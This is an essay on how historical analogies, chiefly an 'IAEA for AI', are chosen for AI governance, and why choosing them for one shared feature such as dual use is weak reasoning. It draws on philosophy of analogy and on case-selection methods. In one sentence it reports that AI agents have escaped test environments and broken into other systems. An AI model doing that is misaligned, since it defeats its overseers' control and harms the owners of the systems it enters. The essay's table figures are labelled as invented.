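# Choosing historical analogies for AI governance, and the risk of selecting them by one shared feature

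## What a historical analogy is and why AI governance relies on them

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, together with the debate over what those rules should be. Proposals in this field often rest on what governments and scientists did about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, air travel or climate change. One prominent current proposal is an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites around the world.

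The idea reached heads of government in September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement with twenty other political leaders as signatories. The Office of the President of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Among other things, the signatories want UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. Støre likened the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico he personally preferred a similar body inside the UN system, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. The Call itself does not mention the IAEA. It is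 not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and neither the United States nor China signed it at the launch.

### The parts of the argument

As reported, the comparison is one sentence long. The full argument would be roughly as follows. Nuclear technology can power cities or destroy them. The IAEA set standards and sent inspectors, and the spread of nuclear weapons stayed limited while nuclear power grew. Advanced AI can also do great good or great harm. An international agency that sets standards and carries out inspections would therefore limit the harm from AI while allowing the benefits.

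A historical analogy is an argument that because a past case resembles a present one, something true of the past case will hold now. The past case is called the source case, and the present problem is the target. For example, someone might use the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the source case and oversight of the most capable AI systems as the target. The lesson they apply is that international standards and inspection can hold back the dangerous uses of a technology without giving up the useful ones. The selection feature is the shared property for which someone picked the source case. In this example, it is that nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that they have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. Other people choose the same source case for different reasons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz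 (2025) identifies two other similarities that writers commonly cite, which are risks on the scale of whole societies and a rivalry between great powers that recalls the Cold War arms race.

Many comparisons for AI, such as "black box" or "alien", are metaphors that don't refer to history. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* defines a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things that have something in common, and an analogy as one that also has a predictive or explanatory effect. The review uses the two words more or less interchangeably, since people seem to process both in similar ways, and says either can be tenuous or ill-suited but not strictly wrong. That seems right for "alien", but it is harder to accept for the IAEA argument, which concludes with a forecast of what an agency would achieve, and that forecast could be wrong.

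A frontier model is an AI model at the leading edge of capability, powerful enough that it might have dangerous abilities. Developers train one by processing vast amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. This processing power, and the hardware that supplies it, is called compute. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to user input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so many companies guard their weights and sell access to the model instead. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

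IAEA inspectors check that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. They track fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, which is hard to produce and can be measured. Applying this system to AI requires a counterpart for each of these parts. Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the counterpart to fissile material, since they are a scarce input that governments could control, and some add the protection of model weights. In the Call, independent evaluators, to whom companies would give access to their models, are the closest counterpart to inspectors, and the capability threshold is the closest counterpart to a significant quantity of uranium. Someone can accept that AI generally resembles nuclear technology and still find that one of these pairs does not match.

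The similarities that matter to an analogy's lesson are structural, meaning that they lie in the causes and relations that produced the past outcome. If nuclear inspection worked because nobody can make a bomb without a scarce and measurable material, then the scarcity of advanced chips may be a structural similarity. A surface similarity is a likeness in topic, wording or image that played no part in producing the outcome. For example, writers often compare the heads of AI companies to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the bomb to employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the wartime bomb programme, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an analysis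 in *Foreign Affairs*. Even if the resemblance is real, the physicists' anxieties did not make uranium easy to count, so sharing them is no evidence about whether inspectors could count anything in AI.

A disanalogy is a difference between source case and target that weakens the lesson. An obvious candidate in Digi24's summary is that inspectors can track nuclear material, while people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. A scope condition is a circumstance that must hold for a lesson to apply. One possible example concerns the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers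 were vulnerable to each other's weapons. If they are right, mutual vulnerability is a scope condition, and anyone drawing a lesson from the treaty needs to explain what would take its place between the United States and China.

The argument also begins with a claim about the past, which may need qualifying. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, calls the NPT the cornerstone of efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, as Anadolu Agency reported in *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. In the same speech, in September 2026, he said that the agency had carried out no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power station. North Korea has a growing weapons programme with no IAEA oversight at all, according to Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief*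 (2026). One can describe this record as a success with exceptions or as a system that works where governments consent to it, and the two descriptions suggest rather different lessons for AI.

### How a case comes to be picked

The remaining terms concern the choice of the source case, which is made before anyone lays out the argument and which readers usually don't see. The candidate pool is the set of all past cases that someone could have chosen under the stated criterion, including obscure ones. If the criterion is "dual-use", the pool includes nuclear technology, industrial chemistry, microbiology, rocketry, encryption software, precision machine tools and fertiliser. Hardly anyone proposes fertiliser regulation as a model for AI. There may be good reasons for that, but the dual-use criterion doesn't provide one, because fertiliser can be made into explosives and so meets the criterion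 as well as uranium does.

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended a certain way, for example looking only at treaties that succeeded. A mild version appears in the line that introduces *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Such cases can show that governing a global risk is possible, but not how often attempts succeed, because the list leaves out the failures.

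A negative case has the feature used to select the analogy but lacks the outcome the lesson predicts. One example from nuclear history is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. Nuclear technology was as dual-use in 1946 as it was when the IAEA opened in 1957, so something else must explain why the plan was rejected and the IAEA was established.

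### The other cases in circulation

People tend to choose a historical case that matches the danger they have in mind. The political scientist Julia Morse observed in the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025) that those who fear an arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while those who worry about uncertainty favour a scientific panel. Others look to particle physics, civil aviation or financial regulation.

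People who want to restrain AI and people who want to win with it both draw on nuclear history. Those who want AI built faster cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme, with British and Canadian participation, that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme in 2024 to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the present race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year.

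The scientific panel that Morse mentions is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It assesses published science but does no research of its own, and it reports to governments, which make their own policy. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose brief on safety and loss of human control came out alongside the Call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

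People who worry mainly about AI accidents cite civil aviation regulation as a model. National authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards for states. People who want researchers to restrain themselves cite the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Biologists had paused certain experiments in recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre to draw up principles for their own field, but the shared venue is only a surface similarity.

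Two people can also agree on the target of an analogy and disagree about the source. Stubb and Trager both want international standards for advanced AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and proposes an international standards body modeled on the boards that govern global finance. A government's preferred precedent will affect whether it negotiates over inspectors or over the membership of a board.

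### Why past cases appeal

AI governance has very little history of its own. No international AI agency has a record of several decades, and AI has caused no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. AI agents have escaped test environments and broken into other systems, but according to Digi24's summary, the consequences are still unclear and remote from most people's lives. Anyone who wants evidence about what a rule will do must therefore look elsewhere. More ordinary regulation also borrows from older fields. Hatz points out that the European Union's AI Act draws on the way product safety law manages risk.

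Time is also short. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general wanted safeguards in place within twelve months, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments that start from an existing model can skip part of the design work, and a precedent can also reassure them that they can act quickly. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former senior official of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses history to offer that reassurance. States swiftly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, so they could act quickly on AI. These precedents are chosen for one shared feature, urgency, which has no bearing on whether AI resembles oil or money laundering in any other way.

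Lawyers also use analogies because officials often find it easier and cheaper to extend an existing law than to write a new one, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The saving is greatest in international law, where negotiating or amending a treaty can take years. The same review cites psychological research for another explanation, that people see new technologies through frames that come readily to mind and feel comfortable with the legal arrangements they already have.

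Finally, a familiar case is easy to explain. A minister who has never heard of model weights will understand "an IAEA for AI". Morse calls such analogies an "easy template", and warns that each governance body grew out of its own political opportunities and constraints, many of which fit AI badly. The phrase can also influence listeners in ways the speaker may not intend. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a comparison with the IAEA, the IPCC or the World Trade Organization can influence which of AI's problems people think need global governance, and whether they believe a new organisation is feasible. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, similarly object that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors.

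Some people cite a past case without wanting a forecast from it. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply the nuclear record to AI and concludes that much of the record's value does not depend on close similarity. It gives writers concepts for describing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, because it is useful to know when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI because the two differ. Hatz's argument is a fair defence of studying the nuclear case, and it answers critics who think a list of differences settles the matter. It gives less support to Støre and Stubb's comparison, at least if they mean that an agency of this type would work. That claim depends on the similarity between the cases, so the reader needs to know when a shared feature justifies a lesson, and what goes wrong when someone picks a case for that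 feature alone.

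## Why one shared feature is weak ground for a conclusion

In the simplest argument from analogy, one thing is P, a second thing resembles it in being M, and therefore the second thing is also P. Norton calls this "bare analogy" in *The Material Theory of Induction*, taking the form from a 1936 logic textbook by George Joyce. The case for an "IAEA for AI" has exactly this form, where M is "dual-use" and P is "made safer by international inspection".

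Some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion, and nobody has found an acceptable formal rule that separates them from the ones that do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do.

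Joyce saw the problem and held that the inference is legitimate if the shared feature is causally connected to the inferred one, and fallacious otherwise. Even that condition may not be enough. Norton gives the example of light, which physicists knew to be a wave. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, and being a wave seemed connected to having one, so physicists posited a medium for light, the ether. The idea fell out of favor after Einstein. A warning against weak analogies would not have helped these physicists, because the analogy looked strong given what they knew at the time.

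The weakness of a single shared feature is no reason to give up analogies. Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people use them mostly in fields they don't yet understand well enough for better arguments, which is a fair description of AI governance. But support for the conclusion has to come from something other than the resemblance.

### Two columns

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse presented analogies as two-column tables, with one column for each domain and corresponding properties side by side. Her simplest table, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, compares the Earth with the moon to consider whether humans live on the moon. Both are spherical, but the Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none. In the row for humans, the table lists them as present on the Earth and has a question mark for the moon.

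The known similarities between the source and the target make up the positive analogy, and the known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not hold in the target. In the argument for an AI agency, dual use belongs to the positive analogy, and the ease of copying model weights belongs to the negative analogy. The success of inspection belongs to the neutral analogy, because inspection has worked for nuclear technology, with exceptions, and people want to know whether it would work for AI.

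Hesse also distinguished horizontal relations, which are the likenesses and differences between the table's columns, from vertical relations, which run down a single column and are typically causal. The feature used to select an analogy establishes only a horizontal relation. For example, the fact that AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use does not show whether being dual-use had anything to do with nuclear inspection working.

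Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy: observable similarities between the source and the target, causal relations within each, and no essential property of the source that the target is known to lack. On her account, for example, the analogy between heat and a fluid was fruitful until scientists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Critics think it is somewhat too strict to require a known causal link between the features two cases share and the feature being predicted. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal also attracted the laboratory fluid, and Franklin predicted that it would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. His prediction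 was reasonable, but it rested on twelve similarities, and he called for an experiment to test it. No one can set up an international agency briefly to test whether states will comply with it.

The word "essential" is also hard to apply, because which features are essential depends on the conclusion. The ability to copy model weights is a serious disanalogy for a lesson about counting dangerous material, but it matters much less for a lesson about how states should share the cost of an inspectorate.

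Adding similarities does not necessarily make an analogy stronger. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things share nine of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that they share any other property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why this fails. Nobody knows how to count properties, so the proportion changes with how someone describes the two things. The known properties are also not a random sample, since an advocate of the analogy will list similarities and a critic will list differences. Adding great-power rivalry, scientists' worries and heavy electricity use to the list for nuclear technology and AI would not improve a forecast unless some of these affected the outcome.

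### Which similarities carry over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the most influential account of the distinction between surface and structural similarity. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) opens with the example that a battery is like a reservoir. The analogy works because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as strong if their shapes differed.

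Gentner distinguishes attributes, which describe a single object (x is large), from relations, which hold between two or more objects (x collides with y). A higher-order relation holds between other statements (x colliding with y causes y to strike z). People interpret an analogy by matching up the objects, discarding their attributes, and trying to keep the relations. They prefer relations that form a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. When someone compares the atom to the solar system, "more massive than" carries over from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron. "Hotter than" does not, although it is also a relation, because heat plays no part in explaining why one body revolves around another.

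Dual-use is an attribute, whereas a lesson about inspection depends on relations, roughly these: a bomb requires fissile material, and inspectors can measure that material, so diversion shows up in the accounts. For the lesson to carry over to AI, there must be a single thing that dangerous systems require and outsiders can measure. Advanced chips are the usual candidate.

Gentner's theory describes how people interpret analogies, which psychologists have tested in the laboratory, but an interpretation can be well structured and false. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, accepts that people still have to check the inferences against what they know about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is also freezing, so it matches Antarctica more systematically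 than ancient Mars does. But ancient Mars was probably warmer and so more favourable to life. The Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold, so the fact that Mars is also cold makes life there less likely.

Nuclear inspection may have achieved what it did in spite of dual-use, the feature for which people now select it as an analogy for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, which creates a dilemma for states that want to limit weapons without losing the civilian benefits. If dual-use was an obstacle to nuclear inspection, AI would share that obstacle, but nobody yet knows whether it would share whatever helped the inspectors overcome it. The nuclear case would then show that inspection of a dual-use technology is possible, but not that inspection of AI is likely to work.

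Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, argues that a good analogical argument must meet two requirements. The first, "prior association", is that the argument must state a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second, "potential for generalisation", is that there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the two that would prevent it.

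Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha's approach tests this analogy by listing the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and checking whether any is known to fail in three dimensions, not by measuring how much boxes resemble rectangles. In a historical analogy, an explanation of why the past case ended as it did takes the place of the proof. Historians dispute such explanations, whereas the proof about rectangles is settled, so even a careful historical analogy is open to the same doubts as the explanation it uses. Bartha claims only that a conclusion reached this way deserves investigation, and doesn't assign it a probability.

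Norton thinks that general schemes like this one will always need another refinement, and that each good analogy rests on a particular fact. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains because he saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The inference was justified because shadows form there in the same way as on Earth. An inference from nuclear inspection to AI would need a similarly specific fact, for example that nobody can train a frontier model without using so many chips that outsiders could detect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this leaves no general way to evaluate most analogies, since the underlying fact is often unclear. That is true, but the disagreement matters little for someone considering an IAEA for AI. Bartha and Norton would both want to know why nuclear inspection worked, and neither would think it enough that both technologies are dual-use.

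### When a single feature settles the matter

Suppose Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same design and engine, in the same condition. John's is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too. John's is also red, but we can't infer that Bob's is red. The cars are equally similar in both inferences. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, use this example to ask what extra knowledge justifies the first inference but not the second. Their answer is a determination rule, which here is that make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine a car's value. They don't determine its colour.

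In the simplest case, with one shared feature P and one inferred feature Q, the rule is:

(∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x: P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

Under this rule, either everything with P has Q or nothing with P does. Anyone who knows the rule needs only one case with P to learn which half is true, and the conclusion about the target then follows with certainty. The source case is needed because the rule alone doesn't establish which half holds. Davies and Russell insist on this, since the source would be redundant if the rule already settled the answer for the target.

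A rule that one feature determines another can make overall similarity irrelevant. In one example, a program had to work out the native language of Jack, who is British, male and six feet tall. It had records of Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman two inches shorter. Because the program had a rule that nationality determines native language, it used Jill's record and answered English, although Giuseppe resembled Jack in more ways.

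If we put the lesson about AI into this form, P is "dual-use" and Q is "strict international control works". The rule would be that strict control works for every dual-use technology or for none, which hardly anyone would accept once it was written down. One success and one failure among dual-use technologies would refute it. If we count states instead of technologies, nuclear history includes both, since inspections worked in many countries and North Korea built weapons.

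Determination rules are of limited use as a general justification of analogy. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every factor that matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy it is meant to support. The rules are more useful for showing how large a claim someone has left unstated. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (Davies, 1988) proposes a statistical counterpart, called uniformity, for cases where a feature affects an outcome without fixing it. Historical cases will rarely provide more than this weaker support, and assessing it requires more than one case.

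### Twenty invented technologies

Suppose a researcher lists 20 past technologies that governments tried to control strictly and records whether control worked. Eight of them share a feature with AI, such as being dual-use. The researcher then splits those eight by whether the technology depended on a scarce input that governments could control.

| Group (all figures invented) | Technologies | Control worked | Rate |
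|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Lack the shared feature | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Have the shared feature | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Have the shared feature and a scarce input | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Have the shared feature but no scarce input | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Learning that a technology has the shared feature only moves the estimate from 35% to 38%. A single case could also reverse the gap between 38% and 33%. If one of the three successes had been a failure, the rate among the eight would be 25%, and the feature would seem to count slightly against control.

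An advocate of strict control can make the case without these numbers by citing only the most famous of the three successes and correctly pointing out that it shares the feature with AI and that control worked. The audience sees one case and one success, and never hears about the five failures or the scarce input, which the famous case also had. An opponent could use the same feature to pick one of the five failures, and neither side would have to say anything false.

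The second feature seems to explain a great deal. Going by the table, control has a 75% chance of working if AI depends on a scarce, controllable input and no chance if it doesn't. The forecast would then depend mostly on a fact about AI that the original comparison left out.

But the sharper rule rests on four cases. If those four were a random sample of similar technologies, the usual 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. There is also a fair chance that the pattern is an accident. Three successes can be distributed among eight technologies in 56 ways, and in four of those all three fall in the group with the scarce input, so a feature with no effect would produce this result one time in 14. An accidental match is more likely if the researcher tried several features before finding this one. With ten irrelevant features, each dividing the eight technologies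 in half at random, the chance that all three successes would share at least one of them is roughly even.

### The reference class problem

Every technology belongs to many groups, and the success rate differs between them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. Thorn explains it in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with a neighbour's dachshund named Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the chance that Flint does may be 5%. But Flint is also a small dog, a brown dog and a dachshund, and the rates for those groups may differ.

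The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic advice is to use the narrowest group for which one has reliable figures. Narrowness and reliability conflict, because each added similarity makes the group more like the target but leaves fewer cases in it. In the invented table, the pool shrinks from 20 to 8 to 4. Requiring a rivalry between two great powers might leave two, and also requiring that the technology could destroy cities might leave one. A group of one always has a success rate of 0% or 100%, which, as Thorn notes, is no use for judging what to expect. Someone who defends the nuclear analogy by adding more similarities therefore ends up with a very close match but no usable success rate.

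Henry Kyburg, another philosopher, proposed that a narrow group should override a broad one only when its figures are precise enough to conflict with the broad group's. The four cases are consistent with any rate from 19% to 99%, which includes the overall rate of 35%, so under Kyburg's rule the researcher would keep the 35%. Thorn argues that following this rule means keeping the broad group's figure too often, and anyone with independent reasons to think that scarce inputs matter would probably agree.

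Sometimes a case belongs to two overlapping groups, neither of which contains the other. Thorn supposes that 60% of small dogs live to twelve, that 40% of boarhounds do, and that nobody has figures for dogs that are both, such as the dog Flint. A sensible estimate of Flint's chance of living to twelve is somewhere between 40% and 60%. AI likewise belongs to several groups, since it is a dual-use technology, a kind of software, and the business of a few large companies. If past attempts at control went differently in each group, a forecast for AI should be a range.

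A group can also be rigged to support a conclusion. Thorn describes one that consists of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than "dachshunds", and it makes Flint's early death look nearly certain. A list of global risks that governments brought under control, with AI added at the end, is built in much the same way, because the other cases were chosen by their outcome.

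A researcher can also broaden the comparison group. Wesley Salmon, whom Thorn discusses in a footnote, recommended the broadest group that is still homogeneous, meaning roughly that no further relevant feature would divide it. In the invented example, five of the other 12 technologies might also have had a scarce input. If control worked in four of those five and failed in the remaining seven, it would have worked in seven of the nine technologies with a scarce input, whether or not they were dual-use. Dropping the dual-use requirement would then increase the evidence from four cases to nine and narrow the interval to between about 40% and 97%.

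### When one feature is enough

However, one shared feature is enough if it caused the outcome. Nationality gave the right answer about Jack, and his other resemblances to Giuseppe were a distraction. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine was known to do. He guessed that meperidine would also have morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Similarly, someone who picks nuclear technology because it depends on a scarce, measurable material, and who has the causes right, doesn't need the Cold War, the anxious physicists or the danger to cities to match as well. Differences between the cases would be an objection only if one of them interfered with that cause.

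I think this defence is correct, and it is also demanding.

Someone defending the analogy has to show that the outcome in the source case would have been different without the shared feature. A single success can't show this, since every other feature of the case was also present when control worked. The evidence has to come either from cases that lacked the feature or from inside the case, such as records of what inspectors measured and which diversions they caught as a result. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks that scientists can sometimes generalise from one careful experiment, if they control the materials well and their background knowledge is secure. Historians can't control their cases in this way, though they sometimes have the background knowledge.

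Outcomes also rarely have a single cause. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right about the role of mutual vulnerability in the nuclear treaty, then scarce material was only part of the cause. The shared feature must also mean the same thing in both cases. If chips, unlike fissile material, are scarce only until more factories open, a control system that relies on their scarcity could fail within a few years, however closely the two cases match today.

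Finally, the conclusion holds only if nothing in the target case cancels the effect. Even if governments could count every advanced chip, a system for supervising training might miss someone who stole a finished model's weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Dual use does badly on these tests because it probably made nuclear technology harder to control. A scarce input does better, at least in the invented table. The first case to study there would be the fourth technology, which had a scarce input but was not controlled. The reason control failed may point to another condition that AI would have to meet for the analogy to hold.

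## How comparative historians choose cases, and what selection bias does

In the invented example of twenty technologies, governments failed to control one of the four that had a scarce input. Suppose a historian studies that failure and finds that the government holding the scarce input was also making money from exporting it. The profits might explain the failure, but not if governments elsewhere made similar profits and kept control. The historian therefore needs other cases for comparison, and comparative historians and political scientists have argued for decades about how to choose them. People who base AI proposals on nuclear or aviation history face the same choice but rarely discuss it at length.

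### Methods of comparison

Most of the methods descend from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, one looks for cases that share an outcome and only one other circumstance, and takes that circumstance to be the cause. If three wedding guests fall ill and oysters are the only food they all ate, the oysters are the suspected cause. The method of difference requires two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If two guests ate the same meal except that only one had oysters, and only that guest fell ill, the evidence against the oysters is much stronger. Mill expected this method to work mainly in experiments, because an experimenter can change one thing and leave the rest alone.

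Both methods need conditions that seldom hold in history. In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon (2004) explains that the outcome must have only one possible cause, that cause must always produce it, and the records of both must be accurate. A single guest who ate the oysters and stayed well would wrongly rule them out as the cause. Mill knew this, and thought it ludicrous to reason about nations this way, for example by asking how something could have helped one country prosper when another had prospered without it. Where chance plays a part, he compared frequencies instead. Westerly winds blow about twice as often in England as easterly ones, so rain would have to come more than twice as often with a west wind to be evidence of a connection.

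Political scientists have adapted Mill's methods into two designs. In one, the most-similar design, the researcher picks cases that match on background conditions but differ in the suspected cause. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, use it to ask whether wealth makes countries democratic. They predicted each country's income from the origin of its legal system and the latitude of its capital, then paired countries with nearly the same predicted income but very different actual incomes. They paired Costa Rica ($5,486 per person) with Benin ($1,163), and India ($2,066) with Singapore ($27,020). They call the model a cartoon because it uses only two conditions. The second pair also shows the risk of relying on a single comparison. In the 1995 data, wealthy countries were almost all democracies, but India was far more democratic than Singapore,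 so someone who compared only those two would conclude that wealth works against democracy.

In a most-different design, the cases share the suspected cause and the outcome, and differ in as much else as possible. The United States and Jamaica differ in size, wealth and form of government. In both, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins the seat, and two parties dominate. This voting rule could explain the two-party politics, but so could the countries' shared history as British colonies. Since neither country uses a different voting rule, the pair provides no evidence of what would happen under one.

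In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), Alexander George and Andrew Bennett recommend a method called structured, focused comparison. It is structured because the researcher asks the same questions about every case, and focused because the questions cover only the aspects that bear on the problem. George and Richard Smoke studied crises in which the United States had tried to deter an adversary, asking how risky the adversary thought its move was and what it believed about American commitment and strength. They distinguished three patterns of failure, in which the adversary presented Washington with an accomplished fact, probed its commitment in a limited way, or applied controlled pressure. Asking the same questions about every case makes the answers comparable, but it doesn't determine which cases belong in the study. Two critics, Christopher Achen and Duncan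 Snidal, complained that George and Smoke's long book presents almost nothing except failures.

### Three errors that go by one name

"Selection bias" has become a loose name for several errors, and the remedy for one doesn't cure the others.

The best-known form of selection bias comes from choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains that someone who studies only countries A and B to learn why they grew quickly collects half the information needed, because whatever A and B have in common may be just as common in countries that stagnated. The error can occur even when nobody has chosen the cases. Suppose that in the sixteenth century, every state that failed to adopt some military innovation lost a war and disappeared. All the states left in the eighteenth century would have the innovation, so even a complete survey of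 them couldn't show that it had mattered.

A researcher can include failures and still choose only famous cases from the candidate pool. Seawright and Gerring accept prominence as a legitimate practical reason to study a case, but it is not a methodological reason to prefer that case to another. How much this biases the conclusions depends on why the cases are famous. If most books are about spectacular successes and disasters, a researcher who knows only those cases will overestimate how often strict rules make a large difference, even with equal numbers of each. The remedy is to list the whole pool, including the dull cases, before choosing from it.

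The third error is to select only cases that share a feature. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether rulers can prevent coups by setting up counterweights, meaning bodies strong enough to check other contenders for power. Of 29 coup attempts against rulers with a high number of counterweights, 21 failed, according to Goertz and Haggard in *Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*. These 29 are all the attempts of this kind in her data, so the 72% failure rate is a reasonable forecast for the next one. But it does not show that the counterweights made the difference. If 72% of the attempts against rulers with no counterweights also failed, the counterweights would appear to have done nothing. De Bruin can make that comparison because her data cover 266 attempts in all, but someone with only those 29 could not.

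A researcher who studied every dual-use technology would learn what tends to follow when governments try to control such technologies. That is much better than studying one famous case, but it would not show whether being dual-use helped or hindered those efforts. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, warn that researchers who look only at cases with a given feature may mistake anything else the cases share for a consequence of it.

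Goertz and Haggard offer a partial answer. They describe researchers who study nearly every case of some rare kind and examine each one for evidence of what the feature did. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, for example, identify 20 social revolutions and report that durable authoritarian rule followed 15 of them. The count alone could be due to chance or to something else about those countries. They support their explanation by tracing, in one country after another, how revolutionaries built a loyal army and how conflict with their opponents united the new elite. Someone using dual-use cases this way would have to trace, in each technology's records, how dual use led to the outcome.

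The short argument for an "IAEA for AI" is open to all three objections, since the IAEA is famous, its supporters count it as a success, and they pick it because nuclear technology is dual-use. Adding the failed Baruch Plan would help with the bias toward successes, but the plan also concerned a famous dual-use technology, so the other two objections would remain.

### Three studies tested again

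Geddes tested three well-regarded arguments in comparative politics on cases she had selected without regard to the outcome. The first was that controlling labour helps an economy grow. Scholars often drew this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments suppressed or co-opted trade unions. Geddes scored developing countries on labour control from 1, where unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly controlled, or violence against workers was severe. She then compared the scores with growth in national income per head from 1960 to 1982.

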